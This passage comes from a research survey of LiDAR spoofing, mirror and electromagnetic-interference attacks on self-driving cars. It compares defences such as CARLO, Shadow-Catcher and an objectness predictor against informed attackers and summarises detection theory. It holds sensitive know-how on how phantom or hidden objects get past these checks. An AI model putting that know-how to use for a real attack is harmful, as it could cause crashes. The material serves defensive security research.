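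Suppose a fake covers every pulse that a real car would block, using points copied from a real car at the same distance. Its 2,000 points fill 12 pillars, about 170 each on average, as the real car's do. The road points underneath disappear as well. The predictor then receives almost the same input from the fake as from the real car, and a network gives the same output for the same input. It therefore very probably depends on the same assumption as the hand-written rules. Training on real objects helps against fakes that look wrong, but it does not protect against an accurate copy.

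The copy may still contain small errors. In a normal scan, the points on a car door lie within a few centimetres of a smooth surface, so a scatter of 10 centimetres might be noticeable. The predictor receives exact coordinates and could have learned this smoothness, but CARLO's 25-centimetre cells are too coarse to show it. An experimenter could test whether the predictor has learned it by moving the points of real cars about 10 centimetres along the line of sight and seeing whether the predictor starts to reject them. Tests with 500 and 1,000 points would also show whether the predictor fails gradually or all at once.

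A check across several scans might use the larger shift of 35 centimetres. If the shifts in successive scans are independent, a fake parked car would typically appear to move 0.35 × √2, or about 0.5 metres, from one scan to the next. At ten scans a second, it would seem to jerk back and forth at about 5 metres a second, which no real car can do. ADoPT already estimates how points move between scans, but it does not check whether the motion is possible.

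### Limits set by physics and limits set by equipment

A real car always blocks the light behind it, but a fake one may appear to do so too. CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the predictor each combine a reliable fact about real objects with an assumption about attackers, and only the assumption becomes outdated when attacks change.

| Limit | Where it comes from | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| A solid object blocks light | Physics | True of real objects, but a complete fake can imitate it |
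| A false point lies on the line of one of the LiDAR's own pulses | Physics | Unchanged for laser attacks |
| About 200 points per scan | Equipment | More than 6,000 on the VLP-16 |
| Less than 8 degrees of the view | Equipment | More than 80 degrees on the VLP-16 |
| Errors in placing points | Equipment | About 10 cm within a scan and 35 cm between scans |

An attack can also appear weak because of the researchers' equipment. Sato and colleagues injected only 28 points into the Ouster OS1-32, mainly because they had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength. An attacker with the right laser might inject many more points, so the result is weak evidence that this sensor is secure.

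Designers can depend less on such limits by stating the number of points at which a defence should fail. Sun and colleagues did this in 2020 when they estimated 1,500 points. Xiao and colleagues limit the attacker to 200 points but do not estimate how far above 200 their predictor would still work.

### Mirrors and electromagnetic interference

A mirror produces false points without a laser. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, placed flat mirrors near a test car fitted with a 128-beam LiDAR. When a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits another surface and returns by the same route, the LiDAR assumes that it travelled in a straight line. It records a point behind the mirror at this distance:

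apparent distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the surface

If the mirror is 4 metres away and reflects a surface 3 metres from it, a phantom surface appears at 7 metres.

The test car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. With the smallest mirror area, Autoware reported an unknown object. With larger areas, it reported a vehicle, at 65% and then 74% confidence. The car stopped for the phantom in every successful attack. The mirror's angle determined whether the car stopped well before a turn or abruptly in the middle of one. For safety, Yahia and colleagues drove at no more than 8 km/h. In each of three simulated runs, with phantoms of about 200, 55 and 25 points, the car braked hard and the vehicle behind ran into it.

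The mirror-attack study did not test CARLO, Shadow-Catcher or the objectness predictor, but the geometry suggests that mirrors would make phantoms harder for all three to detect. A flat mirror preserves the angles between pulses, so points on the phantom have the same spacing as points on a real surface at the apparent distance, and the usual relation between depth and point density holds. The mirror also stops pulses from reaching the road behind it, much as a solid object would.

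The size of the mirror still limits the attack. A 0.6-square-metre mirror facing the sensor from 4 metres away covers at most 2.4 square metres at 8 metres, slightly less than the rear of a typical car. Tilting the mirror reduces this area. Pulses that pass beside the mirror cross the rest of the phantom's box, where CARLO can detect them. If the phantom had only 25 points, most of its box would look empty to both CARLO and the predictor. A phantom made by a large mirror that reflected a complete car would be much harder to detect.

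Mirrors can also hide objects. Yahia and colleagues placed a mirror between the stationary test car and a traffic cone 4 metres ahead, and the cone disappeared from the scan at all four angles they tried. The redirected pulses came back from the ground, so Autoware marked the area as free to drive through. This attack would also defeat the method Guesmi and Shafique describe, which looks for shadows with no reported object in front of them, because the scan contains ordinary ground points where the shadow should be.

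Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera as a countermeasure. It showed the hiding mirror as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt and showed nothing at the phantom's position. But a car that has been parked for hours can be close to the temperature of its surroundings, so software should not delete a LiDAR object just because it gives off no extra heat. The team also suggests training a network to recognise mirror-like reflections from properties such as brightness and pulse width, but this would require a large dataset with labelled materials, which does not yet exist.

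In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked five commercial LiDARs with electromagnetic interference instead of light. Their radio-frequency signals disturbed the receiving circuit, the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's condition and the parts that steer its beam. The attack could add noise, inject or remove points, and even switch a LiDAR off.

Interference with beam steering could undermine occlusion tests. CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and sequential view fusion all use the direction recorded for each pulse to calculate which objects are in front of others, so if that direction is wrong, the result no longer describes the scene. Jin and colleagues discuss protections for both the sensor and the vehicle, but none of the published evaluations of these LiDAR defences includes their attack. An attack that switches off the sensor is easy to notice, however, and the software can respond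 by stopping the vehicle safely.

### When the attacker hides a real object

CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the objectness predictor check only reported boxes, so they cannot restore a car that a removal attack has hidden. Sequential view fusion changes the detector, but it can only score points that are still in the scan.

Xiao and colleagues consider removal attacks less practical than injection because an attacker would have to place a printed object on the road in advance, could hardly choose the victim and could use the object only once. This argument does not apply to lasers, which Sato and colleagues used to hide five real vehicles from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds, in all 100 scans.

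They also simulated the attack's effect on driving with Apollo 7.0, with the vehicle approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h. With the removal rates measured on three of the LiDARs, the vehicle hit the car in all ten trials whenever the attack began at least 18 metres away, and it never hit the car without an attack. At 40 km/h, the vehicle covers 18 metres in about 1.6 seconds, which is less than the two seconds for which Xiao and colleagues expect a typical tracker to keep tracking a missing object. Either Apollo's tracker dropped the car sooner, or it retained the car but the vehicle still did not brake in time.

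A defence that deletes suspicious boxes could even help a removal attack. In the simulated trials, the detector sometimes recognised the car briefly from its remaining points. Sato and colleagues model the displaced points as spread evenly along the line of sight, out to 150 metres at the settings they used. Suppose the attack displaces 90% of the points from the 2,100 pulses in the earlier example, the car is 8 metres away and 4 metres long, and the LiDAR records points up to 100 metres:

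| Position of the points | Number of points |
|---|---|
| In front of the box | About 100 |
| Inside the box | About 250 |
| Behind the box | About 1,120 |

CARLO's ratio is then 1,120/1,470, or 0.76, compared with 0.05 for the same car in normal conditions. At two of the three cut-offs in the 2023 comparison, 0.6 and 0.7, CARLO would delete the car even though the detector had found it. This is only a calculation, but it fits with other evidence: *You Can't See Me* found that PointPillars missed more real objects when CARLO was running.

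An attacker may not need to disturb the whole car. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* describes how to find the parts of a car that matter most to a detector, mainly its edges. In digital tests on nearby cars in KITTI, the attack reduced PointPillars' recall to zero by disturbing 30 one-degree sectors, compared with 50 when sectors were chosen at random.

Besides attacks on detection, Zhang and colleagues' survey of sensor attacks lists attacks that slow the detector down and attacks that mislead the vehicle about its own position or movement. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes the first practical LiDAR spoofing attack on the localisation systems of self-driving vehicles. Such systems estimate position by matching successive scans, so false walls can pull the estimate to one side.

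*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to streets and buildings with many distinctive features, where matching had seemed reliable. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, may take a vehicle out of its lane. CARLO, ADoPT and 3D-TC2 protect object detection and were not designed for this problem. Nagata and colleagues propose comparing the estimated movement with readings from inertial sensors, which a laser cannot affect, and report that this detects the errors with more than 90% accuracy. The vehicle then relies on its inertial sensors until the attack ends.

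### What the ATLAS benchmark found in 2026

In the ATLAS benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors on simulated injection and removal attacks, using 195 drives from the Waymo dataset. For injection, they added 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points copied from real cars. Some phantoms kept a fixed distance from the vehicle, while others stayed in one place on the road. For removal, they disturbed sectors of 10 to 60 degrees, using removal rates from Sato, Suzuki and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Attacks lasting 3.2 seconds alternated with clean periods of the same length.

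Detectors that scored better on clean data were more resistant to removal but less resistant to injection, as five of the nine illustrate. The table uses the largest stationary phantoms and the widest removal sector.

| Detector | Score on clean data | Successful injections | Successful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| DSVT | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
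| MSF-8f | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

LoGoNet also uses camera images, but this gave it no clear advantage against phantoms that only the LiDAR could detect. Better detectors resisted removal only when it was incomplete. The attack removes 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector, and a strong detector can still use the rest. When the sector is narrowed to 20 degrees, the attack removes every point, and its success rate was between 94% and 100% against every detector.

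MSF-8f and PTT combine measurements over time but still depended mostly on the current scan. CenterPoint-4f, which combines four scans, did too. With a 40-degree removal sector, the attack succeeded about 47% of the time when it affected only the current scan and about 90% when it affected all four. When the current scan was clean again but the other three were still affected, success fell to about 15%. Earlier scans therefore offer limited protection at the start of an attack, but the detector recovers quickly when the attack stops.

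Zhang and colleagues suspect that pasting objects between training scenes weakens detectors against injection. Sato and colleagues compared versions of PointPillars trained on different datasets and found a similar trade-off between resisting removal and resisting injection. The versions trained on nuScenes and Lyft, another driving dataset, recognised cars from as few as 10 points, which made them resistant to removal but vulnerable to injection. The versions trained on Waymo data and by Apollo showed the opposite pattern. The basic design was the same, so the difference must come largely from training, but the comparison does not isolate pasted objects as the cause.

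The memory that Zhang and colleagues added to one detector was an attempt to reduce both weaknesses. The detector, PHiM, processes each scan in sectors. The added module, Latent Occupancy Tracking, predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied, compares the prediction with the new measurements and filters out those in which it has little confidence. The results were disappointing:

- **Removal:** the attack success rate fell slightly at every sector width, for example from 86.8% to 82.3% at 60 degrees.
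- **Injection:** the rate rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points across the six settings.

The module also raised PHiM's score on clean data from 49.0 to 54.3. Since better detectors tended to be easier to fool with injected points, the higher injection rate may come more from this improvement than from a fault in the module. Zhang and colleagues trained both versions on only a twentieth of the Waymo data, so the effect might differ with the full dataset.

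ATLAS did not test any of the LiDAR defences compared here, and its phantoms would be difficult for them. Most of the phantoms are at least 15 metres away, and the Shadow-Catcher paper recommends its defence only up to about 10 metres. The average KITTI car at 15 to 20 metres returns 405 points, so a phantom of 500 to 1,000 points is at least as dense as many real cars, although the exact counts depend on the sensor. Running CARLO and the objectness predictor on the benchmark would show how quickly they fail as the number of points grows.

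### Protection inside newer sensors

Newer LiDARs have two features that hinder spoofing, although manufacturers probably added them to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when the next one will come, and the false points land at the wrong distances. In the five sensors that Sato and colleagues measured, the typical error ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres. Pulse fingerprinting gives each measurement a recognisable pattern, such as two pulses with a certain gap, and the sensor rejects most echoes that do not match.

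Timing randomisation reduced the average success rate of injection attacks from at least 80% to between 16% and 34% on five detectors trained on KITTI. The benefit varied greatly with the training data, as the PointPillars results show.

| Training data | Injection success without randomisation | Average with randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's own data | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
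| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The last two results may be too pessimistic. Sato and colleagues ran every version on a KITTI scene, so most of them received data from an unfamiliar sensor. They also counted an attack as successful if any reported box overlapped the target area at all, which is much easier to meet than the standard in ATLAS.

Fingerprinting, by contrast, worked better against removal than injection. On the Hesai XT32, the only sensor in the study that used it, about 100 false points still got through. That many can fool most detectors, so injection success fell by only 3% on average. Removing 100 points from a car does little harm, so removal success fell by 63% on average, and the simulated vehicle avoided a collision in every trial. This protection may already be out of date, because the removal attack that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues developed in 2025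 can also work against sensors with fingerprinting. But they ran their removal tests on a vehicle running Autoware at 5 km/h on a private road, using a VLP-32c, which has no fingerprinting.

A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match but would shorten the sensor's range. Eye safety limits the total laser power, which has to be divided among the N pulses in each measurement. The range falls roughly by a factor of √N, so using four pulses instead of one would halve it. Timing randomisation doesn't shorten the range in this way, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs.

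Software defences could make fingerprinting more useful against injection. Fingerprinting would limit the number of false points, and the software would reject fakes made from so few. A fake made from 100 points chosen at random from a car lets most of the pulses pass through, which CARLO and the objectness predictor were built to detect. No one appears to have tested fingerprinting together with these defences.

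Timing randomisation is less effective against removal, because an attacker can scatter a car's points without predicting individual pulses. In the simulated drives, a sensor with randomised timing led to as many collisions as the older models when the attack began at 17 metres or more. Sato and colleagues suggest looking for the random noise that this attack leaves in the scan. Suzuki and others have proposed examining the raw signal inside the LiDAR instead, but Nagata and colleagues point out that most commercial sensors do not make that signal available. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) covers detection as well as attacks on moving vehicles. Either detection method could warn the vehicle that part of its view is unreliable, but the vehicle would still have to slow down or use another sensor to find out what is there.

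## Attackers who know the defence

A manufacturer has to assume that attackers will eventually learn how a vehicle's defences work, because researchers publish defence designs and anyone can buy a car and reverse-engineer its software. An adaptive attack uses this knowledge to fool the object detector and its defence at the same time.

Learned defences seem especially exposed. Attackers fool a detector by calculating how changes to the input alter its output, and they can do the same to a defence network running beside it. Training that network on genuine objects does not remove this weakness. Hand-written rules aren't safe by default either, since an attacker can read their thresholds.

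Designers of LiDAR defences reply that attackers who know a defence still face physical limits. Sun and colleagues argue that CARLO relies on properties that are "highly difficult, if not impossible" to break. An attacker may know exactly how CARLO counts laser pulses and still be unable to block 2,000 of them with 200 false points. If the designers are right, the same limits also protect learned defences, provided that the network has learned to use the physical difference between real and false objects.

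### CARLO and sequential view fusion

CARLO's slower check measures how much of a reported box the laser light has passed through, so a fake looks more genuine if the detector draws a smaller box around it. Sun and colleagues tested an attack on Apollo 5.0 that was meant to make the detector report a car and shrink the car's box, but CARLO still stopped it.

The attack could only rotate the whole group of false points around the sensor or change the group's distance, and Sun and colleagues give this as the reason the box barely changed size. The trial does not show how CARLO would cope with an attacker who could also rearrange the points within the group.

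The team put the same restriction on its attack against sequential view fusion, which scores points in the front view before passing them to the detector. The attacker's goal was easier here, because the optimisation targeted only the front-view network and did not also have to fool the detector. No fake reached an average score of 0.2, while points on real vehicles averaged about 0.73. The attack's failure at this easier task is better evidence than the CARLO trial.

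*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* describes a frustum attack, which got past both defences by putting false points in the same line of sight as a real object. Nearly all of these fake objects passed CARLO, because few pulses appeared to travel through them. They also passed sequential view fusion, because they agreed with the front view. Shadow-Catcher did poorly both at catching them and at accepting genuine objects. Two checks that compare LiDAR with camera images missed them too, because the images show a real object in that direction.

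The frustum attack stays within the rules of occlusion by placing a fake object behind a real car, where those rules allow an object to have few points. A fake there may be less useful for causing an emergency stop, because the attacked vehicle should already be keeping its distance from the real car. But the result contradicts the claim that occlusion constrains an informed attacker everywhere on the road.

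### Shadow-Catcher and MirrorGuard

Hau and colleagues tested Shadow-Catcher against an invalidation attack, which adds false points to a real object's shadow so that the vehicle dismisses the object as a ghost. The attacker knows exactly how the defence works and has to fool its trained classifier.

The team calculated which numbers and sizes of clusters an attacker could produce with 20, 40, 60, 100 or 200 points, starting from a shadow with no clusters. With 200 points, the attacker could produce anything from one cluster of 200 to 33 clusters of six, the minimum size. The classifier treated the object as genuine throughout this range, so the attacker would need 200 points or more to succeed.

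This trial covers every outcome within the budget, so it does not depend on how well someone optimised an attack. It also favours the attacker by assuming they can put each point exactly where it is needed. The starting point is less favourable to the attacker, because 8.3% of genuine shadows had at least five clusters and 4.6% had at least ten. An attacker could target these objects and might need fewer points, because their shadows already look more like those of ghosts.

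The attack would also remove points from the object itself, because in strongest-echo mode each false point in the shadow replaces an echo from the object in front. Two hundred false points could remove about 44% of the 455 points that an average pedestrian returns at 5 to 10 metres. The detector might then miss the pedestrian, which would leave Shadow-Catcher with no box to check.

Mirror attacks avoid the point budget because they create false objects from real reflections, as Yahia and colleagues showed. *MirrorGuard* (2026) defends against them using a different physical limit, the brightness of the phantoms. In its real-world recordings, phantoms were only 0.14 to 0.17 times as bright to the LiDAR as the background at the same distance. An attacker who knows this could try reflecting a brighter object, but a white parked car produced a phantom only 0.135 times as bright as the background.

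The MirrorGuard team therefore made the phantoms brighter in software. At about twice the recorded brightness, the test still confirmed the phantom in all 18 simulated drives, and in the same scan as before. Recall averaged 81.6% in simulation and 89.3% on real recordings. Even then, the phantoms were only about a third as bright as the background, so the rule has a considerable margin. This supports the physical argument better than the CARLO trial does, because the phantoms were brighter than any the researchers had managed to produce with a mirror.

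Other rules do not rely on a physical limit. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) argues that filters for isolated points and loose clusters reduce simple attacks, but that an informed attacker can arrange false points to resemble a real object. In its tests of methods that estimate the area a LiDAR can see, a small number of false points misled the traditional algorithms, while a network trained on attacks was more resilient. It therefore seems to matter more whether a defence relies on a physical limit than whether it is hand-crafted.

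### Full access to the objectness predictor

Xiao and colleagues gave an attacker the structure and parameters of the local objectness predictor. The attacker tried to raise the detector's confidence and the predictor's score at the same time, using a stronger optimiser than in the main tests. The ranges below cover both versions of the predictor, PointNet and DGCNN, at voting thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6.

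| Detector | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with the predictor | Share of successful fakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 44.78–45.61% | 12.53–22.17% | 51–72% |
| PointRCNN | 8.56–8.78% | 3.25–5.14% | 41–62% |
| PV-RCNN | 12.53–12.58% | 5.58–6.58% | 47–56% |

The DGCNN version at the stricter threshold gave the best result on PointPillars, a fall from 44.78% to 12.53%. The predictor had removed at least 70% of fakes in most cases against ordinary attacks, but did so in only one of 12 combinations when the attacker knew the defence. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks differ in other ways, but it suggests that knowing the defence helped the attacker, though not enough to defeat it.

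The attack succeeded only about 9% to 13% of the time against undefended PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, so its success rates on these detectors are a poor test of any defence, including the predictor. PV-RCNN's precision corresponds to about 37 false boxes for every 100 correct ones on clean scans and 256 under attack. With the predictor running, the number fell to between 55 and 66. The attack evidently produced many false boxes that did not count as successes, and the predictor deleted most of them.

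Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attack struggled because its two goals are unrelated and so hard to achieve together. The optimiser may instead have combined them badly. Attacking the predictor alone would help to separate these explanations. If the attacker still couldn't raise the predictor's score, 200 points might be too few. If the score rose easily, a better way of combining the goals might defeat both networks.

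The team did not adapt its copied-car attack, because it involves no optimisation. The trial therefore leaves out the fakes that keep the shape of real car parts.

### Patches that avoid detection

A patch designer has more freedom than a laser attacker. The designer can choose almost any pattern that fits on the object and uses colours the printer can produce. In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues tested patches designed to evade particular defences.

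| Defence | Result against informed attackers | Explanation given by the team |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | Remained relatively robust | Its large segmentation model is hard to optimise against |
| DIFFender | More robust than NutNet | It includes random steps |
| Jedi and Zmask | Remained relatively robust | Hiding what they look for weakens the patch |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Easier to bypass | A smoother patch can still work |
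| Segment and Complete | Easily bypassed | Attackers can optimise against its segmenter |

The explanations for Jedi and Zmask are more reassuring than those for PAD and DIFFender. Jedi and Zmask detect properties that a patch needs to work well, so a patch altered to avoid detection loses some of its effect. PAD and DIFFender hold up because an attacker has trouble finding useful changes, and a better search method could remove that obstacle.

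However, Jedi and Zmask did poorly even against ordinary patches. NutNet did best against those patches but was more vulnerable than DIFFender to informed attackers, which a manufacturer would miss if it compared defences only on ordinary patches. Segment and Complete failed against another team's attacks even though its designers had trained it on patches optimised to fool it.

Certified defences are an exception because their guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the design, as long as the patches stay within the guarantee's limits.

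### Making the rest of the scene agree

In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether checks that compare an object with its surroundings are harder to evade, because the attacker has to keep the whole scene consistent. They attacked SCEME, a defence that summarises how each object relates to the rest of the image and passes the summary to an autoencoder trained on normal examples of that object's class. SCEME flags the image if the autoencoder reconstructs the summary poorly. They set the threshold so that SCEME wrongly flagged 10% of clean images.

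The next table shows how often an attack fooled both the detector and SCEME on two collections of everyday photographs. Each figure is the share of attacks that fooled the detector multiplied by the share of those that also passed SCEME's check.

| Attacker's goal | PASCAL VOC, unaware of SCEME | PASCAL VOC, informed | COCO, unaware of SCEME | COCO, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an object's label | 19% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
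| Hide an object | 30% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
| Create a fake object | 39% | 66% | 15% | 57% |

In one example, the attack made the detector label a car as a television and the car park around it as a table, which fits better with a television than a car park does.

Keeping the network's parameters secret offered little protection. The team trained its own copy of the detector and SCEME on different photographs, attacked the copy, and used the resulting images against the original. On PASCAL VOC, the combined success rate was 81% for changing labels, 74% for hiding objects and 66% for creating them.

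A roadside attacker has less control, because a patch covers only one area, while this attack made slight changes throughout the image. When Yin and colleagues allowed changes only within the target object, combined success fell to 59% for changed labels and 33% for fake objects, though it remained at 79% for hiding. Attacks on COCO also tended to succeed less often when a photograph contained more objects, as street scenes usually do. The results are strong evidence against relying on a learned context check in digital images, but weaker evidence about PhySense, which also uses an object's size and its behaviour over time.

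### Ten detectors that failed

Computer vision researchers had learned to distrust untested defences some years earlier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods from seven papers for detecting attacked images. Some trained a second network, while others used statistical tests or blurred the image, and all ten failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

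The experiments covered three levels of attacker knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker does not know that a defence exists. At the middle level, the attacker knows the type of defence but has to train a substitute, as in the experiment on SCEME. At the highest level, the attacker knows the defence's parameters.

Six of the ten methods did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the methods, five gave no extra robustness, three gave only a little, and the other two helped only on simple images.

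A defence can do well in an ordinary test and still fail against an attacker who knows about it. On pictures of handwritten digits, two detectors trained on attacked images caught about 98% of new attacks when the attacker did not know about the detectors. When the attacker did know, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the image had to be only about 10% larger. On small colour photographs, the increase was less than 5%.

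Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious way of combining the attacker's two goals often made a defence look much stronger than it was. This warning applies to the LiDAR trials because Xiao and colleagues report one way of combining the goals. Their 12.53% success rate is therefore a minimum for what an informed attacker can achieve. More failed attempts with the same method would not lower the risk from a better attack.

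In their experiments the attacker could alter any pixel, and slightly changing many pixels was often enough. A laser attacker can make large changes, but only to a limited number of points, so their results do not show that LiDAR defences must fail too.

### How a detector becomes a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Many researchers had assumed that noticing an attack was much easier than giving the right answer despite it. The theorem links the two tasks and has two premises:

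- **A proper distance:** there is a measure d of how far apart two inputs are, and it is a metric. Among other things, this means that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). This is the triangle inequality.
- **A robust detector:** the detector labels the clean input x correctly. For every input within distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the input.

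From such a detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust to attacks of half the size, ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂, which an attacker may have changed. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever input x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives:

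d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector never accepts a wrong label within ε of x, so the label of x′ must be correct. If the detector is this robust on only a fraction of inputs, the classifier is robust on at least that fraction.

The search would take far too long to use in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does, so a slow classifier of this quality would still be a breakthrough. The theorem is therefore a check on claims about detectors. One published detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against attacks of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best classifier known reached only 30% at that size.

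For 12 of the 14 detector defences in the survey, the claimed robustness would imply a classifier far more robust than the best available. Tramèr attributes this mainly to tests that used only fixed attacks, which weren't adapted to the defence. The theorem doesn't prove that these detectors fail, or that robust detection is impossible. Certified defences closely fit the relationship it predicts. On one image dataset, a certified detector had 37% accuracy at a given attack size, and a certified classifier had 39% at half that size.

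### Which premises hold on the road

The first premise fails for patches, as Tramèr points out. Suppose an attacker turns image A into image B by adding a patch of 50 by 50 pixels in one corner, then turns B into C by adding another in the opposite corner. Each patch covers 2,500 pixels. But if the image is 416 pixels square, a single patch covering both changes would have to fill the whole image, or 173,056 pixels. This is far more than the 5,000 pixels of the two separate patches, so the proof does not work.

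Counting changed pixels would give a proper metric, but the detector would then have to withstand changes to scattered pixels as well as patches, which patch defences are not meant to do. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reject their results, though Carlini and Wagner's practical warning still applies.

LiDAR fits the first premise better, because the number of echoes that differ between two scans, compared pulse by pulse, is a metric. An attacker limited to 200 points changes at most 200 echoes. However, the second premise would require a defence to cope with every change to 200 echoes, including removed points, and the claims for CARLO and the objectness predictor cover only injected objects. Restricting changes to a 10-degree sector does not solve the problem if the attacker can choose the sector, because two attacks in different directions do not fit into one sector.

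The defences also differ in what they do after finding an attack. The detectors in the theorem reject the whole input, while CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the objectness predictor delete a box and pass the corrected list to the rest of the software. These three are already claimed to give the right answer under attack, so the theorem does not reveal a stronger implied claim.

The idea behind the proof, which Tramèr compares to error-correcting codes, is still useful. These codes let a receiver recover a message after some of its symbols have changed. If any two valid messages differ in at least D places, the receiver can detect up to D − 1 errors and correct up to (D − 1)/2. A road with a car and the same road without one can be treated as two valid messages, so the average point counts from Hau and colleagues give a rough upper limit on what a perfect defence could do.

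| Object and distance | Echoes that differ, D | Changes it could detect | Changes it could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 5–10 m | 2,040 | 2,039 | 1,019 |
| Car, 15–20 m | 405 | 404 | 202 |
| Car, 25–30 m | 117 | 116 | 58 |
| Pedestrian, 5–10 m | 455 | 454 | 227 |
| Pedestrian, 10–15 m | 207 | 206 | 103 |

The table assumes a defence with exact information about what both scans should look like. A real vehicle doesn't have this information, and partly hidden objects make the comparison harder. The figures still show the distances at which the physical argument holds. At 5 to 10 metres, an attacker with 200 points can't make a scan of an empty road look like a scan of a complete car, however much they know. At 25 to 30 metres, the same attacker can copy the average car completely, and no test of a single scan could distinguish the copy from the real thing.

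Newer equipment can inject thousands of points into some sensors, more than any limit in the table. An attacker with this equipment would not need to know the defence. Zhang and colleagues note that roadside spoofing requires only the LiDAR's publicly available scan pattern, not the parameters of any network.

A physical gap also protects a vehicle only if the software uses it, and undefended detectors such as PointPillars did not. A network added as a defence can have its own weaknesses, and full access helps an attacker find them. With 200 points at 5 to 10 metres, a nearly perfect defence is physically possible, but one in eight informed attacks on PointPillars got past the objectness predictor at its best setting. Those failures come from what the network learned, so better training could reduce them without changing the sensor.
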